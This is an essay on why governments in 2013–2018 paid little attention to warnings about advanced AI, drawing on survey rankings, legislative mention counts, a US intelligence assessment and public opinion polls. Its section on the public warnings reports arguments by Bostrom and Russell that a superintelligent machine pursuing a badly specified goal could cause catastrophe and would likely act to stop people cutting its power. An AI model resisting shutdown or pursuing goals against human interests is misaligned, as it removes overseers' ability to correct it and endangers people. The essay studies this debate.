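# Why political leaders gave AI risk little attention in the mid-2010s, and why digital policy turned on privacy

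## The warnings about AI, and how issues reach a government's agenda

Between about 2013 and 2018, several scientists and technology entrepreneurs warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. Heads of government, ministers and legislatures spent little time on the matter. Their digital agendas centred on privacy and data protection, the body of law on how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. The period runs from June 2013, when the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began disclosing the scale of American and British electronic surveillance, to May 2018, when the European Union began applying its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

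AI has no agreed definition. The American legal scholar Ryan Calo describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) as a set of techniques for approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition with machines. The field dates from the 1950s and went through two cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment before its revival in the 2010s. That revival rested on machine learning, in which a system improves at a task over time, often by finding patterns in large datasets. Researchers had worked out nearly all of the techniques decades earlier, as Calo notes, and faster computers and more data later made them useful.

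### What AI could do between 2012 and 2018

Specialists usually date the AI revival to the autumn of 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a yearly contest for labelling photographs. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that adjusts itself as it processes examples. Given five guesses per picture, theirs missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, against about 26 per cent for the next best entry. Investment in AI start-ups followed, rising from $282 million in 2011 to about $2.4 billion in 2015, according to the *Global Risks Report 2017* from the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings.

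In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game far harder for computers than chess. In June 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind later language models. A year later OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, released the first of its GPT models. The chatbots that made these models famous came only in 2022.

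By 2015 AI researchers had had real successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving cars, but each system was narrow, meaning that it did one kind of task. AlphaGo could not play chess or explain its moves. In the same month as AlphaGo's match, Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot from Twitter because it was posting racist abuse. Nobody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Australian computer scientist Mary Anne Williams told Calo that robots were about as smart as insects.

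### The public warnings

The warnings concerned what might come after such systems. In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines much more capable than people. He argued that such a machine might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal. In his best-known example, a machine given the task of making paperclips destroys the Earth to get the materials. It would do so without malice, because its goal leaves out most of what people care about. Bostrom did not call this outcome inevitable. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shared the concern, described the same difficulty in the Forum's 2017 report as the "King Midas" problem. He wrote that people may fail to state their objectives completely, and that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to stop anyone from cutting its power.

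Better-known people soon took up the theme. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He was also increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). The press preferred his more colourful comparison, as in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December, according to an agency report on Rappler, a Philippine news site. In the interview behind the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it could redesign itself faster than people, limited by slow biological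 evolution, could keep up.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern about AI in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, which Engadget covered the same day in *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and he expected AI to become a serious concern a few decades later. The questioner also asked whether end-to-end encryption could offer any protection, but Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* shows that Gates did not answer that part. Hawking had also moved from AI to the internet in his BBC interview, where he discussed the difficulty of countering terrorists online without giving up freedom and privacy.

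A more sober open letter appeared between the Hawking and Gates statements. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, issued it after holding a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The signatories included Russell, Hawking, Musk, the three founders of DeepMind and the neural-network pioneers Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 15 January Musk announced a $10 million gift for research along the letter's lines, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported.

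The letter was public by January 2015, although the Forum's 2017 report dates it to late 2015. Two notices from 11 January confirm the earlier date. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for the Future of Life Institute, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) listed early signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The text now on the institute's website, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is dated 28 October. The Forum may have relied on the reprint by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which the journal *AI Magazine* published on 31 December. Officials therefore had almost all of 2015 to read the letter.

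The open letter was mild, which partly explains its broad support. The signatories called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls", and proposed no law. A signature is poor evidence that the signatory feared extinction. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed the letter but dismissed the idea that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. Calo wrote in 2017 that such fears came almost exclusively from people who had never worked in AI, with Russell among a handful of exceptions. Galanos's thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), similarly argues that famous non-specialists did more than specialists to shape public and official views of AI. It draws on historical documents and 25 interviews with specialists based in Britain, so it is better evidence of how the field saw the debate than of what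 influenced ministers.

### Extreme AI risk and nearer harms

The phrase "AI risk" covers accidents, lost jobs, unfair decisions and loss of human control. Extreme AI risk is the risk of catastrophe or human extinction, usually from systems more capable than people. Many who wrote about AI at the time made a similar distinction. The BBC separated short-term fears for millions of jobs from Musk's long-term fear. In the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015), a signatory of the open letter divided the letter's research priorities into short-term ones, such as getting the most economic benefit from AI, and long-term ones.

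Politicians had reason to treat the nearer harms of AI differently, because these resembled problems that governments already handled, while no ministry was responsible for machines that did not yet exist. Job losses belonged to labour and welfare policy, and researchers had estimated their possible scale, though the results varied widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, while a 2016 study of 21 rich countries, using another method, put the figure at 9 per cent of jobs. Courts could hear complaints about the secret algorithms that American judges consulted when sentencing defendants. States began talks in 2014 on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, under an existing United Nations convention on conventional weapons, but by early 2017 they had not agreed how to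 proceed.

Some people who worked on AI's more immediate harms saw extreme AI risk as competing for attention. Calo argued that focusing too much on an "AI apocalypse" could distract policymakers from those harms and discourage research on them, though he conceded that even a remote chance of such a catastrophe would deserve some thought. His argument assumes that attention is scarce, which is also the starting premise of political scientists who study agendas.

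### How issues gain political attention

A political agenda is the limited set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. The most widely used account of how things get onto it comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk applied his framework to AI in an essay addressed to people who wanted governments to act on extreme AI risk, Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. In this account three streams run largely apart from one another:

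- The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to find intolerable and think government can and should do something about. Statistics can bring a condition to notice, and so can a focusing event, a sudden and visible event such as a school shooting.
- The policy stream holds the remedies that specialists have worked out. Most of them die. Survivors tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values.
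- The politics stream consists of the public mood, the pressure of organised groups, and changes of government or of legislative majority.

When the streams meet, a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect a problem to a solution and urge officials to adopt it. Bill Clinton, for example, made health reform a priority in his 1992 campaign, but he could not get his bill through Congress and the window closed.

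Much of an entrepreneur's work is framing, or presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. Perry and Uuk give the example of disabled people who cannot use public transport. Officials who see this as a transport problem may buy some special vans, but if they see it as a civil rights problem, they must refit the buses and subways so that everyone can use them. More information does not settle which view is right, since both sides may agree on every fact. The frame also determines which department or committee takes charge of the issue and which ones have no claim to it.

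In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that a small circle of specialists handles most issues for years with little outside interference, until a sudden burst of attention in which policy may change a great deal. One of their cases was civil nuclear power in the United States, which officials and industry ran quietly in the 1950s, when it was associated with cheap energy and progress. Opponents later associated it with accidents and waste and took the dispute to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress, and officials and industry lost their exclusive control. On this view, long neglect is normal for an issue and does not show that anyone judged it unimportant.

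*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes two earlier bursts of this kind over AI in the United States. In the early 1960s, AI drew the White House's attention as a threat to jobs. President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the decade, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national committee on automation. Interest faded when the promised machines failed to appear.

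The next burst came in 1983. The issue was framed differently this time, but neither burst had anything to do with losing control of machines. In 1981 Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI scientist whose field had lost much of its funding, praised a $500 million Japanese computing project at a conference in Tokyo. He then went home and toured computer science departments to warn of the danger it posed, and later made the case to the public in a book with Pamela McCorduck. Within months of the book's publication, the US responded with new programmes, including a ten-year, billion-dollar military effort, and European governments launched their own. Feigenbaum was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and he succeeded by linking AI to a fear that politicians already had.

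### The case of AI in 2015

At the start of 2015, extreme AI risk had famous advocates, a new open letter, and some recognition among people who advise governments. As CSER noted, the Forum's risk report for that year named AI among technologies whose dangers nobody could fully assess in the laboratory, and allowed that some of these dangers might be existential. But there was nothing to measure or observe. Researchers disagreed by decades about when AGI might arrive, and no accident had shown the public what the danger looked like. The Forum's 2017 report cited the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015 as examples of narrow AI having unforeseen effects in the real world, but governments had encountered those as questions about trading rules.

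Remedies had also been proposed, mostly in academic papers. Perry and Uuk list proposals from before 2015 that include a complete moratorium on AGI research, regulation, an international treaty, review boards at universities, and a faster American programme to build a friendly AGI first. Some of these conflict with each other, and a minister could hardly have turned most of them into a bill. Musk had asked for oversight without naming a body to carry it out. The open letter's remedy, more research, was practical, and any government could have afforded it. But the research could also go ahead without government support, and within days Musk had provided $10 million for it.

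Little was happening in the politics stream. Calo searched for hearings on AI in either house of the US Congress and found none before 2016. Perry and Uuk think that AI risk gives people little incentive to organise, because the harms seem remote, abstract and uncertain while the remedies are costly. The campaign against autonomous weapons supports their view. Its members had a concrete object to oppose, a simple demand for a ban, and a diplomatic forum in which to make it, and they secured talks but not a treaty. Extreme AI risk had only a few small research institutes and some celebrities drawing attention to it.

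Kingdon's framework fits this outcome well, but it is much easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, and it doesn't explain why so little was happening in the politics stream. Leaders may have been too busy with other crises, judged the evidence too weak, or attended to AI under other names.

AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was the nearest thing to a focusing event in the whole period. Perry and Uuk call it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and note that it set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Congress held its first hearings on AI that year. In November, the World Economic Forum (2016) published the views of nearly 900 experts on which emerging technologies most needed better governance, and AI and robotics came first. But AlphaGo's victory showed AI's ability and hurt no one, and like the Japanese project of the 1980s,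 it was easiest to present as a story about which country was ahead.

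## Where leaders and officials placed AI among the world's threats

Heads of government seldom publish a ranking of the dangers that worry them. The best substitutes are a yearly survey by the World Economic Forum, the transcripts of legislatures, and the threat assessment that the head of American intelligence gives to Congress. AI hardly appeared in the survey or the transcripts before 2016. The evidence from 2016 on is more mixed. AI ranked first when the Forum asked people to compare new technologies, but it stayed off the lists of the world's leading risks.

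### The Forum's survey before the famous warnings

Each year the World Economic Forum asks business leaders, officials, academics and campaigners in its network to judge a list of global risks. It collected the responses for *Global Risks 2015* (2015) between mid-July and the end of September 2014, when Bostrom's book had only just appeared and Musk and Hawking had not yet made their best-known remarks. The results therefore reflect opinion just before the public warnings.

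The Forum received 1,120 questionnaires and kept the 896 that were at least half complete. Respondents gave each of 28 risks two scores from 1 to 7, one for how likely it was to occur within ten years and one for the damage it would do worldwide. The Forum averaged the scores for each risk.

AI appeared among the Forum's 28 risks only as an example of "massive and widespread misuse of technologies", alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering (large-scale intervention in natural systems, usually to limit climate change) and synthetic biology (building new organisms from standard pieces of DNA). That risk was in neither of the Forum's two top-ten lists.

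The World Economic Forum's news article *Top 10 global risks 2015* (2015) reported that conflict between states ranked first for likelihood, followed by extreme weather, failure of national governance, state collapse, unemployment, natural catastrophes, failure to adapt to climate change, water crises, data fraud or theft, and cyber attacks. Water crises ranked first for expected damage, followed by infectious diseases, weapons of mass destruction, conflict between states, and failure to adapt to climate change. The rest of that list included energy price shocks, fiscal crises, unemployment, loss of biodiversity, and the breakdown of critical information networks.

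Recent news influenced these rankings a good deal. The World Economic Forum noted that geopolitical risks had been largely absent from the top places for about five years, then took three of the top five for likelihood. Respondents answered during the summer of the war in eastern Ukraine and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and AI had produced no comparable event.

Two technological risks made the likelihood list, and both concerned data and networks. The World Economic Forum defined data fraud as the wrongful exploitation of private or official data on an unprecedented scale, whether by criminals or with state backing. This definition covered much of what people feared after the Snowden disclosures, as well as ordinary theft. Someone uneasy about digital technology in 2014 could therefore record that concern under either of two obvious risks unrelated to AI.

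A respondent who shared Bostrom's worry had no category that fit it well. The word "misuse" describes a terrorist with an engineered virus much better than the machine in Bostrom's paperclip example, which nobody misuses. By the 2017 edition the Forum had changed the label to "adverse consequences of technological advances" and specified that these could be intended or unintended, which fits extreme AI risk more closely.

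Only 8 per cent of the respondents, or about 70 people, worked in government, and none was a head of government. Another 41.5 per cent worked in business and 18 per cent in academia. About a fifth were under 30, because the Forum had also surveyed its network for young people. By field, 41 per cent were in economics and 16 per cent in technology. Ministers meet and listen to such people, so the responses are some guide to ministers' concerns. But the Forum had asked respondents to think ten years ahead, which few elected politicians have much reason to do, so the survey is more likely to overstate leaders' interest in a distant risk than to understate it.

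### The page on AI in the 2015 report

AI had a low standing even though the World Economic Forum knew about it. One of the report's three special chapters covered emerging technologies and included a full page on AI, titled "rise of the machines". The text was more sober than the title. It listed recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson computer and Google's self-driving car, and noted that a machine able to take over any kind of human work remained elusive.

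For the long term, the Forum cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Respondents expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and much more capable machines a few years or decades later. The Forum wrote that the results could be "catastrophic" if people handled this transition badly. It dismissed the film plot in which a machine suddenly becomes conscious and malicious, and adopted Stuart Russell's description of the core problem as aligning AI goals with human goals. If designers got the goals slightly wrong, people might be no more able to stop the machine than chimpanzees can stop humans.

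That is the central argument that AI poses an extreme risk, summarized in a few sentences for Davos attendees at about the time of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Nearer-term problems got more space. The longest paragraph covered workers who might lose their jobs faster than they could retrain, the law on self-driving cars that must weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, and who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon broke international law. It also mentioned the trading programs that nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital in 2012.

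In the same chapter, the Forum also argued for acting early. States had taken 60 years to reach agreement on biological weapons and 80 years on chemical ones, so the Forum thought it was never too soon to start discussing a new threat. It admitted that this was awkward in practice, because heavy early regulation may stop a useful technology from developing, while waiting too long may allow irreversible damage.

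The report's advisory board included Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister and later president of the European Commission, and Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, Peru's environment minister. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, was also a member. Membership doesn't prove that either minister read page 40, but it makes it hard to argue that people in government had no access to the case for extreme AI risk. A more likely obstacle was that the case filled one page of a long report about other things. The Forum's news article on the report mentioned AI once, in a sentence on the pace of innovation.

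### AI at the head of the new technologies

Two years later, the World Economic Forum asked about AI directly in its survey for *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017), which ran from 7 September to 15 October 2016, about six months after AlphaGo's victory. For the first time, the survey had a set of questions on 12 emerging technologies, including "artificial intelligence and robotics", biotechnologies, blockchain, geoengineering and space technologies. After dropping incomplete answers, the Forum had 745 respondents, of whom 10.6 per cent, or about 80, worked in government. The Forum had probably released a result from the same survey in November 2016, when it put the number of experts at nearly 900.

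Respondents used a seven-point scale, with each point covering a range of probabilities, to rate how likely each of 12 technologies was to bring significant benefits within ten years, and how likely it was to bring severe negative consequences. The average score was 5.6 for benefits (a probability of 55 to 75 per cent) and 3.8 for harms (25 to 45 per cent). No technology scored higher for harm than for benefit. AI and robotics scored above average on both, as did biotechnologies and new computing technologies.

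Respondents also picked the three technologies they thought would most worsen each of the Forum's five categories of risk. AI and robotics came first for economic, geopolitical and technological risks, but not for societal or environmental ones.

The Forum also asked which three of the 12 technologies most needed better governance, meaning rules, norms, standards and institutions. More than 40 per cent of respondents chose AI and robotics, and more than 40 per cent chose biotechnologies. If they had chosen at random, each technology would have received 25 per cent. None of the other ten came close to the top two, according to the World Economic Forum's article on the results, *Do you understand the risks of technological progress?*

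The World Economic Forum found the result curious, because respondents had given geoengineering and networked sensors roughly the same scores for harm but seldom chose them as needing better governance. AI and biotechnology differed from those two in having large expected benefits. The 40 per cent should therefore not be read as a measure of fear, since respondents may have wanted rules for AI partly to secure its benefits, as an investor might want clear rules before putting money into driverless cars.

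AI was also less governed than biotechnology. The United States had had a federal framework for biotechnology since 1986, and 196 countries had ratified the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. AI was only lightly governed in most of the world, according to the World Economic Forum, and the rules that did apply to it often came from other areas of regulation. Industrial robots fell under international product standards, while online translation, internet search and speech recognition, which all relied on machine learning, fell under rules on the use of data. An official who dealt with these systems in 2016 could reasonably have seen them as a data issue.

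### How AI could lead one list and be missing from another

The same 745 people also scored the World Economic Forum's main list, which by then had 30 risks. AI was still only an example, now under "adverse consequences of technological advances", a risk that did not reach the top five for either likelihood or impact. The Forum printed the leading risks of each edition side by side, and the table gives the five most likely in the four editions from 2014 to 2017. The wording of some risks changed between editions, so the comparison is rough.

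| Place | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income disparity | Interstate conflict | Involuntary migration | Extreme weather |
| 2 | Extreme weather | Extreme weather | Extreme weather | Involuntary migration |
| 3 | Unemployment | Failure of national governance | Failure to limit or adapt to climate change | Natural disasters |
| 4 | Climate change | State collapse or crisis | Interstate conflict | Terrorist attacks |
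| 5 | Cyber attacks | Unemployment | Natural catastrophes | Data fraud or theft |

Extreme weather is the only risk in every column. Migration entered the list in first place in the 2016 edition, after more than a million people had reached Europe in 2015. Technology appears twice, as cyber attacks and as data fraud. It appears only once in the matching lists for impact, in 2014, as a breakdown of critical information infrastructure. Weapons of mass destruction headed the impact list in 2017.

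AI's two results are consistent because the questions were different. For the questions on governance and worsening risks, people had to name three of 12 technologies, even if none worried them much. Someone could think AI the most troublesome of the 12 and still expect more harm from drought, war or terrorism, which were not on that list.

The main list also grouped AI with other technologies, including geoengineering and synthetic biology, in a single item. Respondents had to give the item one score even if they feared AI but thought geoengineering was a fantasy, so a separate score for AI cannot be recovered.

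Respondents probably expressed much of their worry about AI in their scores for other risks on the list. Someone who expected AI to destroy jobs could give unemployment a high score. Someone who feared autonomous weapons could score interstate conflict higher, and someone who feared automated hacking could do the same for cyber attacks. The finding that AI did most to worsen economic and geopolitical risks suggests that respondents saw it more as a cause of familiar risks than as a separate risk.

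The method was also poorly suited to a remote catastrophe. Most specialists thought human-level AI was decades away, so even a reader persuaded by Bostrom could reasonably call it unlikely within ten years. The impact scale had a maximum, labelled "catastrophic" from the 2017 edition, so a respondent who expected human extinction could not rate it any higher. Averaging also hides a worried minority. If one respondent in ten had given an item the full 7 for impact in 2014 and everyone else had given it 4, the item would have averaged 4.3, while the average for all 28 risks was between 4.7 and 4.9 on both scales.

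For these reasons, AI's absence from the top ten is weak evidence that the respondents had considered extreme AI risk and dismissed it. The choice of risks on the full list is better evidence of how much priority AI had. The Forum's staff and advisers reviewed the list between editions, renaming some risks and adding one on failures of global governance for 2017. They had printed the argument about superintelligent machines twice, but they still did not list AI as a separate risk. They also left AI and automation out of the 13 long-term trends that respondents judged alongside the risks. The only digital trend was growing connectedness, which the 2017 edition called "rising cyber dependency".

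The 2017 report's chapter on AI was similarly cautious. The World Economic Forum wrote that preparing for machines able to improve themselves beyond human level might be prudent, or "even morally obligatory". It added that forecasts for AGI ran from the 2030s to never, and concluded that superintelligence was still a theoretical threat. A busy reader could have come away thinking either that preparation was warranted or that the threat could be set aside for now.

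### Mentions of AI in three legislatures

Transcripts have an advantage over surveys because they record what politicians chose to talk about. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly Stanford University series on the state of the field, counts mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in the proceedings of the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments. Mentions were few in all three before 2016. They then climbed, apparently peaking in 2018 in Britain and Canada, while the American count kept rising.

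The research firm Bloomberg Government counted every congressional bill, committee report and Congressional Research Service report that contained at least one term specific to AI. According to the AI Index, the number in the Congress of 2017–2018 was more than ten times that of earlier Congresses. This fits Calo's finding that neither house had held a hearing on AI before 2016.

AI may have remained a minor subject even after a tenfold rise in mentions, because it started from so few. The AI Index did not search the same transcripts for "privacy" or "climate change", so its counts show when legislators began to talk about AI but not how far it trailed other subjects. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that AI made up 1.06 per cent of substantive speech in 33 parliaments in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in 2026. Since its share was this small even after chatbots had made AI famous, its share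 in 2014 must have been tiny.

The counts have weaknesses, some of which the AI Index pointed out. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the consultancy McKinsey searched the websites of the three legislatures for the two full phrases. In the American record, each count is an event in which somebody used either phrase, and an event may be only the reading of a bill. In Britain and Canada, each count is a single remark. Comparing the three countries is therefore not useful, though the trend within each is still informative.

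A search for two phrases also misses people who discussed the same thing in other words. In the mid-2010s the usual policy term was "big data". American web searches for it began rising sharply in 2011, two years before those for "machine learning", according to the AI Index. A member of parliament who was worried in 2014 about a bank's automated refusal of loans would probably have spoken of big data, profiling or algorithms, and one worried about factory jobs would have spoken of robots. The counts therefore probably understate how much legislators talked about the nearer harms of AI. They are more reliable for extreme AI risk, since it's hard to give a speech about superintelligent machines without using the words "artificial intelligence". The low counts before 2016 are fairly good evidence that legislators in these chambers had hardly discussed the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom.

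Many of the speeches behind the rise in mentions of AI after 2016 may have been about research funding, new jobs or a local company rather than the risks of AI.

American agencies were buying AI while Congress said almost nothing about it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records that federal departments spent about $300 million on AI-related contracts in the 2015 fiscal year. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on keywords in the contracts and sellers have a reason to add fashionable ones.

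Most senior executives were not talking about AI in public either, although they had more immediate reasons than politicians to follow it. The AI Index also looked at earnings calls by some 3,000 companies listed in the United States. AI came up in 0.01 per cent of the calls in 2010 and in only 0.42 per cent in 2018, after several years of heavy investment in the field.

### The American intelligence assessment of February 2016

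One senior official, James Clapper, did present AI to a legislature as a threat. As US director of national intelligence under President Obama, he oversaw the country's intelligence agencies and submitted a written assessment of the dangers facing the United States to Congress each year. He presented the 2016 assessment to the Senate on 9 February, a month before AlphaGo's match. *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016) gives AI its own heading on the first page of the main text. The heading is second in the chapter on cyber and technology, after the "Internet of Things", the network of connected household and industrial devices.

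Clapper gave AI two paragraphs. He distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which he thought was perhaps still decades away. He wrote that wider use of AI could make systems more vulnerable to cyberattack, make attackers harder to identify, help foreign states develop weapons and intelligence systems, cause accidents and disputes over liability, and put people out of work. The United States led the world in AI research, but foreign states were increasing theirs. His one example of harm that had already happened was in the stock market, where false data and unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms had caused large swings.

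These concerns were wide-ranging for early 2016 and included accidents as well as hostile acts, but not people losing control of a highly capable machine. Clapper mentioned general AI only to define it and place it in the future. Most of his second paragraph is about how an adversary might disrupt critical infrastructure or national security networks by deceiving an automated system. The intelligence agencies saw AI mainly as another thing an enemy could attack or use.

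AI appeared near the front of the document, but Clapper wrote that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. He did tell senators that cyber was the leading threat to the country, and he had said the same in a speech the week before, according to Defense Daily's *Clapper Reiterates Cyber As Top Threat*. AI therefore reached the senators as a small part of the problem he ranked highest. This brought it attention it would hardly have received alone, but also defined it as a problem for people who protect networks.

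The following pages covered threats that officials could count. Terrorism alone took up more than two of the document's roughly 30 pages. Clapper reported that more than 36,500 foreign fighters from over 100 countries had travelled to Syria since 2012. The FBI had arrested about 60 supporters of the Islamic State group in the United States in 2015, up from about a dozen the year before. North Korea had tested a nuclear device on 6 January, five weeks before the hearing.

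Alongside his remarks on AI, Clapper warned that badly secured devices in homes, vehicles and the electricity grid could threaten the privacy and integrity of data. He added that intelligence services might in future use the same devices to identify, monitor and locate people, and he saw opportunities in the new technology for American intelligence collection. This was a delicate public statement less than three years after the Snowden disclosures. It touched on a dispute that American officials and companies were already having with each other and with Europe, while the two paragraphs on AI touched on no such dispute.

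## What the public and the press worried about

Elected politicians have more reason to follow their voters than to follow the experts at Davos, and polls from the mid-2010s show little sign that many voters feared AI. If many had, politicians would have lost support by ignoring the warnings. Most Europeans liked robots, although slightly less each time pollsters asked. Many people had barely heard of AI, and Americans who considered its dangers worried more about privacy and surveillance than about catastrophe.

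### Pew's surveys of global threats

In the spring 2017 round of its international survey, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asked 41,953 people in 38 countries whether each of eight possible dangers was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. Poushter and Manevich (2017) reported the results in *Globally, People Point to ISIS and Climate Change as Leading Security Threats*.

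In the median country, 62 per cent of people called the Islamic State group (ISIS) a major threat, and 61 per cent said the same about climate change. The figure was 51 per cent for both cyberattacks from other countries and the condition of the global economy, and 39 per cent for refugees from countries such as Iraq and Syria. It was 35 per cent for the power and influence of the United States, and 31 per cent each for that of Russia and China. AI was not among the eight threats, although the interviews began almost a year after AlphaGo's victory.

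People tended to name dangers their own country had already experienced, and no country had experienced anything similar with AI. In Lebanon, which borders Syria, 97 per cent called ISIS a major threat. In Greece, after years of economic crisis, 88 per cent called the global economy a major threat and 98 per cent thought their own economy was in a bad state. In the Netherlands, the figures were 21 and 12 per cent. Across all 38 countries, the two answers about the economy had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

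Pew had run an earlier round between 25 March and 27 May 2015, soon after the open letter on AI and Gates's remarks. It asked about seven issues, and again AI was not one of them. *Climate Change Seen as Top Global Threat* (Carle, 2015) gives the results for 45,435 people in 40 countries. The median share who were "very concerned" was 46 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for global economic instability, 41 per cent for ISIS, 31 per cent for Iran's nuclear programme and 30 per cent for cyberattacks. Tensions between Russia and its neighbours, and China's territorial disputes, came last.

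Pew had changed its question, so the much higher 2017 figures don't show that people had become more afraid. People seem to call something a major threat to their country more readily than they say they are very concerned about it. In Germany, 56 per cent called climate change a major threat in 2013, only 34 per cent were very concerned about it in 2015, and 65 per cent called it a major threat in 2016, when Pew had returned to the earlier wording. German opinion is unlikely to have swung that far and back in three years. Comparisons between rounds with the same wording are safer. Between 2013 and 2017, the share calling climate change a major threat rose from 48 to 59 per cent in Britain and from 64 to 89 per cent in Spain.

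Cyberattacks were the only digital danger on either list. In 2015 more than half the public was very concerned about them in only two countries, the United States (59 per cent) and South Korea (55 per cent). Carle noted that both had recently suffered well-known attacks. Two years later cyberattacks ranked first among threats in Japan and second in the United States, Germany and Britain. Many people could evidently worry about a technical and largely invisible danger once it had harmed people and been widely reported.

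### What a missing question can show

Respondents who feared superintelligent machines had no way to tell Pew's interviewers. The absence of AI from the two lists is therefore evidence of what pollsters thought prominent enough to ask about, but it isn't direct evidence of what the public thought about AI. Pew revised its list as the news changed. It had added refugees by 2016, and by 2017 it had dropped Iran's nuclear programme, which was on the list in 2015, after Iran reached an agreement with the major powers.

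Pollsters also need questions that people can answer, and a question about AI in 38 countries might have drawn many guesses. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected several polls on how familiar people were with the subject. In 2017 fewer than half of EU residents said that they had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. Nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with it, and only 9 per cent of the British public had heard of "machine learning".

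Pew's omission of AI may also have slightly reduced officials' attention to it, since statistics help officials notice problems. A minister who read Pew's results would learn how many voters feared ISIS or cyberattacks but find no figure for AI.

### European opinion on robots

The European Commission's regular Eurobarometer polls included questions about robots. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined the rounds of March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, which covered 80,396 people in 27 countries. They combined three answers into a score from 0 to 9: the respondent's general view of robots, whether robots were good for society because they help people, and whether robots were necessary for work too hard or dangerous for humans. The average fell from 6.2 in 2012 to 6.0 in 2014 and 5.8 in 2017. Europeans still leaned towards approval in 2017, and the fall was small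 by Gnambs and Appel's own standard.

The fall was larger for robots at work. On another scale from 0 to 9, Europeans' comfort with having a robot assist them in their job went from 5.1 in 2012 to 5.0 in 2014, then dropped to 4.2 in 2017. Over the same five years, they became slightly more comfortable with a robot operating on them, though the average was still only 3.2. Comfort with driverless cars also rose a little after 2014, from a low starting point. Europeans had become warier of working alongside robots, but not of intelligent machines in general.

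Gnambs and Appel suggest this happened because people mostly see what a technology could do for them while it is remote, and give its drawbacks more weight as it comes closer. The polls cannot test this explanation, because pollsters questioned different people in each round and never asked them the reasons for their answers. If it is right, though, people should worry about lost jobs long before they worry about machines that do not yet exist.

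The questions could hardly have picked up the second kind of worry, because interviewers began by describing a robot as a machine that assists people, with examples such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and search and rescue after disasters. This led respondents to think of useful appliances. Even so, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), the first round found widespread concern that robots would take people's jobs, although more than two-thirds of EU citizens had a positive view of robots.

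Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reported that, in the second round, 82 per cent of people who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60 per cent of those who had not. This may be because people who already liked robots were more likely to try one.

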